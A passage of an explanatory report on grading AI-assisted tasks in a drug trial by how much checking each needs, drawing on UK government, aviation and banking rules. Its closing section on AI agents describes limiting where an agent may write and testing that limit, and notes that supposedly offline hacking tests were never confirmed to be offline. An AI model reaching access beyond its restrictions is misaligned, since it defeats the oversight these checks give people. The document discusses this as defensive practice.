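*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's guide to checking analysis, requires someone other than the analyst to check every piece of work, even a simple spreadsheet. How much they check depends on the complexity of the analysis and the damage an error could do. Analysis is business-critical if it has a significant influence on funding or operations, if a department needs it to carry out its business plan, or if an error could have significant legal, economic or reputational effects.

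A department can check a calculation less thoroughly if it is one part of a broad evidence base. It should check more thoroughly if the method is new, the analysis affects the public, or someone is reusing old work for a new purpose. The same assessment applies to AI and other systems whose workings are hard to see. According to the guide, simple work with little bearing on a decision doesn't need months of checking.

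The UK government's *Addendum to the Aqua Book* (2023) says departments should publish lists of their business-critical models. The Ministry of Defence (2025) published a list for April 2025 but not for the year before. It used the older criteria and doesn't expect the new edition of the Aqua Book to change which models are on the list. This suggests officials can agree on the most important models even when the wording of the rules changes.

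Deciding which tasks are important doesn't guarantee that the checks on them work. The Department for Education's quality assurance missed an error in its school funding allocations for 2024–25, even though those allocations were clearly important. The department later published an independent review, so other departments could learn why the checks had failed.

The energy department trains staff with a model that contains deliberately planted faults, according to the Government Analysis Function. The exercise introduces them to the department's records of quality checks. It could also show how many of the faults people find, which a department needs to know before it relies on their reviews.

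### Grading five tasks from the anaemia trial

The anaemia trial's company could grade its own tasks by asking three questions:

1. What does the output feed?
2. Would anyone see an error?
3. Can the company undo the error's effects?

If nothing important depends on the output, light requirements are enough. If a result or decision depends on it, the requirements should be moderate when people would readily see an error and strict when they probably wouldn't. When to check depends mainly on whether the result can still be corrected. If it can, the company can check the work later, but if someone is about to take an irreversible action based on it, the check has to come first.

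The table applies these questions to five tasks that a company might class as operational and put in the lowest tier.

| Task | What the output feeds | Would people see an error? | Can the company undo it? | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling team meetings | Staff calendars | Yes, when somebody fails to turn up | Yes | Light |
| Coding adverse events | The safety tables | Often not | Until someone acts on the tables | Strict |
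| Writing the code for the main result | The estimate of the drug's benefit | Often not | Until someone acts on the estimate | Strict |
| Drafting the results text | The regulator's reading of the results | Yes, if someone compares it with the tables | Until someone acts on the text | Moderate |
| Drafting the cover letter | The handling of the application | Usually, and quickly | Yes | Light |

Three of the five tasks move to a higher tier. Under the Duke meeting's three levels, the two strict tasks would probably have started at the middle level, but the results text would still have counted as low-risk drafting.

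Scheduling meetings stays in the lowest tier. Booking a meeting for three in the morning annoys people but doesn't alter the trial's data. If the company later lets the same tool book patients' blood tests, it has to grade that use separately, because a late test can affect the results.

**Coding adverse events** means turning a description of a side effect into a standard medical term. Black stools can be a sign of bleeding in the gut or a harmless effect of iron tablets, which many people with anaemia take. Suppose nine patients on the drug and two on the placebo have black stools caused by bleeding. If the AI codes six of the nine and one of the two as discoloured stools, the safety table shows three cases of bleeding against one. Both are standard terms, so a reader of the table has no reason to suspect an error.

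The company can recode the events later if it keeps the hospitals' original descriptions. But a safety board may review the coded events during the trial and let patients stay on the drug, and recoding can't undo the doses they then receive. Before each board meeting, a person should therefore code the serious events without seeing the AI's choices. The company could check a random sample of the other events before the final analysis.

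**The code for the main result** needs the strictest checks, even if a programmer considers the request routine, because an error like the faulty merge directly affects the estimate. The company should count patients at each step, test the code on invented patient data with a known result, and have someone write a second program without help from the same model. The company can still correct the result after submitting it to the FDA, but if nobody finds the error before approval, doctors may prescribe the drug based on a wrong result.

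**The results text** needs moderate checks because each claim can be compared with a table. If the draft contains 60 claims and each comparison takes two minutes, the check takes two hours. However, a reviewer who only checks the text's claims against the tables won't notice that the draft has left out a rise in liver enzymes. The reviewer also has to start with the tables and check that the text mentions every result that matters.

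The cover letter stays in the lowest tier because a wrong date or application number is easy to correct and doesn't alter the evidence. But a sentence in the letter about how well the drug works would need the same check as the results text.

Other people could reasonably grade some of these tasks differently. A company that has an independent team coding every adverse event might rate the AI's coding as moderate, because that team would probably notice many of the AI's errors. The grade would have to go back up if the company disbanded the team.

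### What grading would cost

There appear to be no published figures for the total cost of tiering AI tasks in a clinical trial. The Forum for Aeronautical Software offers some evidence from aviation. Drone makers had complained that qualification limited the tools they could use and held back innovation, and the forum answered that the rules are less daunting than they look. The forum is a user group of the bodies behind the standards, so it has an interest in that answer, but the numbers of objectives partly support it.

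Suppose a project uses 40 tools, of which 25 need no qualification, 12 are TQL-5 and three are TQL-1. Together, they have to meet 396 objectives, compared with 3,040 if all 40 were TQL-1. Tiering clearly removes a lot of work, but the 87% reduction in objectives doesn't translate into an 87% reduction in costs, because some objectives take far more work than others.

A trial team may ask a language model for dozens of new scripts a week, whereas an aviation team can use a tool for a long time after qualifying it. If the trial team had 10,000 AI tasks and spent ten minutes grading each, grading would take almost 1,700 hours. It could instead start with the trial's important results, trace which files and steps feed them, and grade kinds of use rather than individual tasks. With 100 kinds and half an hour for each, grading would take 50 hours.

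The checks would take more time than the grading. As an invented example, suppose 300 of the 10,000 tasks need strict checks that take four hours each and 1,000 need moderate checks that take half an hour each. The total, including the grading, is 1,750 hours, compared with 40,000 hours for giving every task a strict check. The saving depends on the share of tasks that need strict checks. If half of the tasks did, the strict checks alone would take 20,000 hours.

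For a task that feeds the main result, a better check can cost little compared with the expected harm. In the earlier example of two scripts that convert haemoglobin units, reviewers caught half of the errors, and the expected harm from the script behind the main result was $100,000. If 20 more hours of checking at $100 an hour raised the share caught to 90%, the expected harm would fall to $20,000. The company would spend $2,000 to prevent $80,000 of harm, while the same spending on the script for the internal dashboard would prevent 40 cents.

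The company may not bear all of that harm, though. It pays for the 20 hours, but patients suffer if a wrong result leads to the approval of a bad drug. So a check can look expensive to the person who approves the budget even when its benefit to society is well above its cost.

Companies may also apply stricter checks than the rules require. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the US bank regulator had to correct misinterpretations of its guidance on models. It confirmed that small banks needn't validate their models every year and that examiners wouldn't criticise a bank merely for how often it did so, if its approach suited its risks. A drug company that fears an inspection may likewise apply the full set of checks to its meeting scheduler. To avoid this, regulators could publish examples of uses that only need to be listed, as some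 commenters on the FDA's draft requested.

Tasks in light tiers also need an occasional check that they belong there. Suppose the company gives 8,700 tasks light treatment, but 2% of them feed the main result. If someone traces the later use of 100 randomly chosen tasks, there is an 87% chance of finding at least one that was misplaced. The tracing takes 25 hours at 15 minutes per task. Finding one misplaced task wouldn't reveal the others, but the company could then look for tasks of the same kind.

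### Unknown later uses

Nobody can grade a use that doesn't exist yet, such as a future safety report based on side-effect labels that an AI made for an internal dashboard. Aviation partly avoids this problem because a team qualifies a tool for a particular system, so evidence from one project doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The Federal Reserve and the Government Analysis Function likewise expect people to reconsider a model or analysis before using it for something new.

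For the side-effect labels, the company could store a short note with the data, such as "checked 50 of 8,000 labels, for dashboard use only". This takes almost no work, but it fails if someone copies the labels into a new spreadsheet without the note. To prevent that, a program that builds safety tables could reject any file without a record of its checks.

Checking everything as if it might one day support a drug application would bring back the cost that tiering is meant to avoid. It makes more sense for the company to keep the original records so that it can check the labels properly if their use changes. A company that deletes the doctors' notes after labelling them loses this option, so it has a stronger reason to check the labels thoroughly at the start.

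### Datasets with many users

Some datasets matter mainly because many people use them. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of population projections, which may need more checks than any single decision based on them would justify. Suppose a projection has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, and 200 local councils use it and would each lose £50,000 if it were wrong. Each council's expected loss is £1,000, so none of them would pay £20,000 for a thorough check. Their combined expected loss is £200,000, so it could be well worth the producer paying for one check.

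The producer needs some idea of who the users are. Inside a company, a data lineage record can show that 40 trials depend on one conversion script. With a public dataset, the producer may see only the number of downloads and can't tell a student exercise from a drug application. Publishing exactly which checks were done would help users decide what else to test, but it wouldn't settle who should pay for a check that benefits all of them.

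### General-purpose agents

An AI agent can schedule a meeting in the morning and rewrite the trial's merge script in the afternoon. If a company gives the agent a single tier, it has to choose the strictest tier that any of the agent's tasks needs, which would make even scheduling a meeting expensive. Assigning a tier to each use avoids that expense, but an agent may take hundreds of steps without anyone deciding in advance what the uses are.

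The company could control where the agent's work goes. It might let the agent write freely in a working folder but require a check before any file enters the folder that supplies the trial's analysis datasets. The agent could then draft ten versions of a script, and only the version the company wants to use would need a strict check. The OCC's framework similarly begins with the actions a bank permits an agent to take. The EU's draft rule on joint outputs would also help, because a company couldn't escape a check by dividing one influential job among several agents.

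This arrangement replaces thousands of decisions about tasks with a few decisions about access, which makes it the most promising way to limit the work of tiering. But someone has to check that the access restrictions work. Anthropic's hacking tests were supposed to run on machines without internet access, but nobody had confirmed that the machines were offline. The company in the anaemia trial could test its restriction by telling its agent to save a harmless file in the protected folder and seeing whether the system blocks it.

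People can also bypass the folder. If a statistician asks the agent for an average and types the answer into the report, no file crosses the boundary. To prevent this, the company would have to require that every number in the report come from a checked program, which is good practice even without AI.

Model updates cause another difficulty. When a qualified aviation tool changes, the FAA expects the team to analyse the effect of the change. Likewise, a company that had relaxed its checks because one version of a language model tested well would have to test the next version. If a company instead checks the scripts themselves before using them, it can keep using the approved scripts after an update, because a new model doesn't change existing code.
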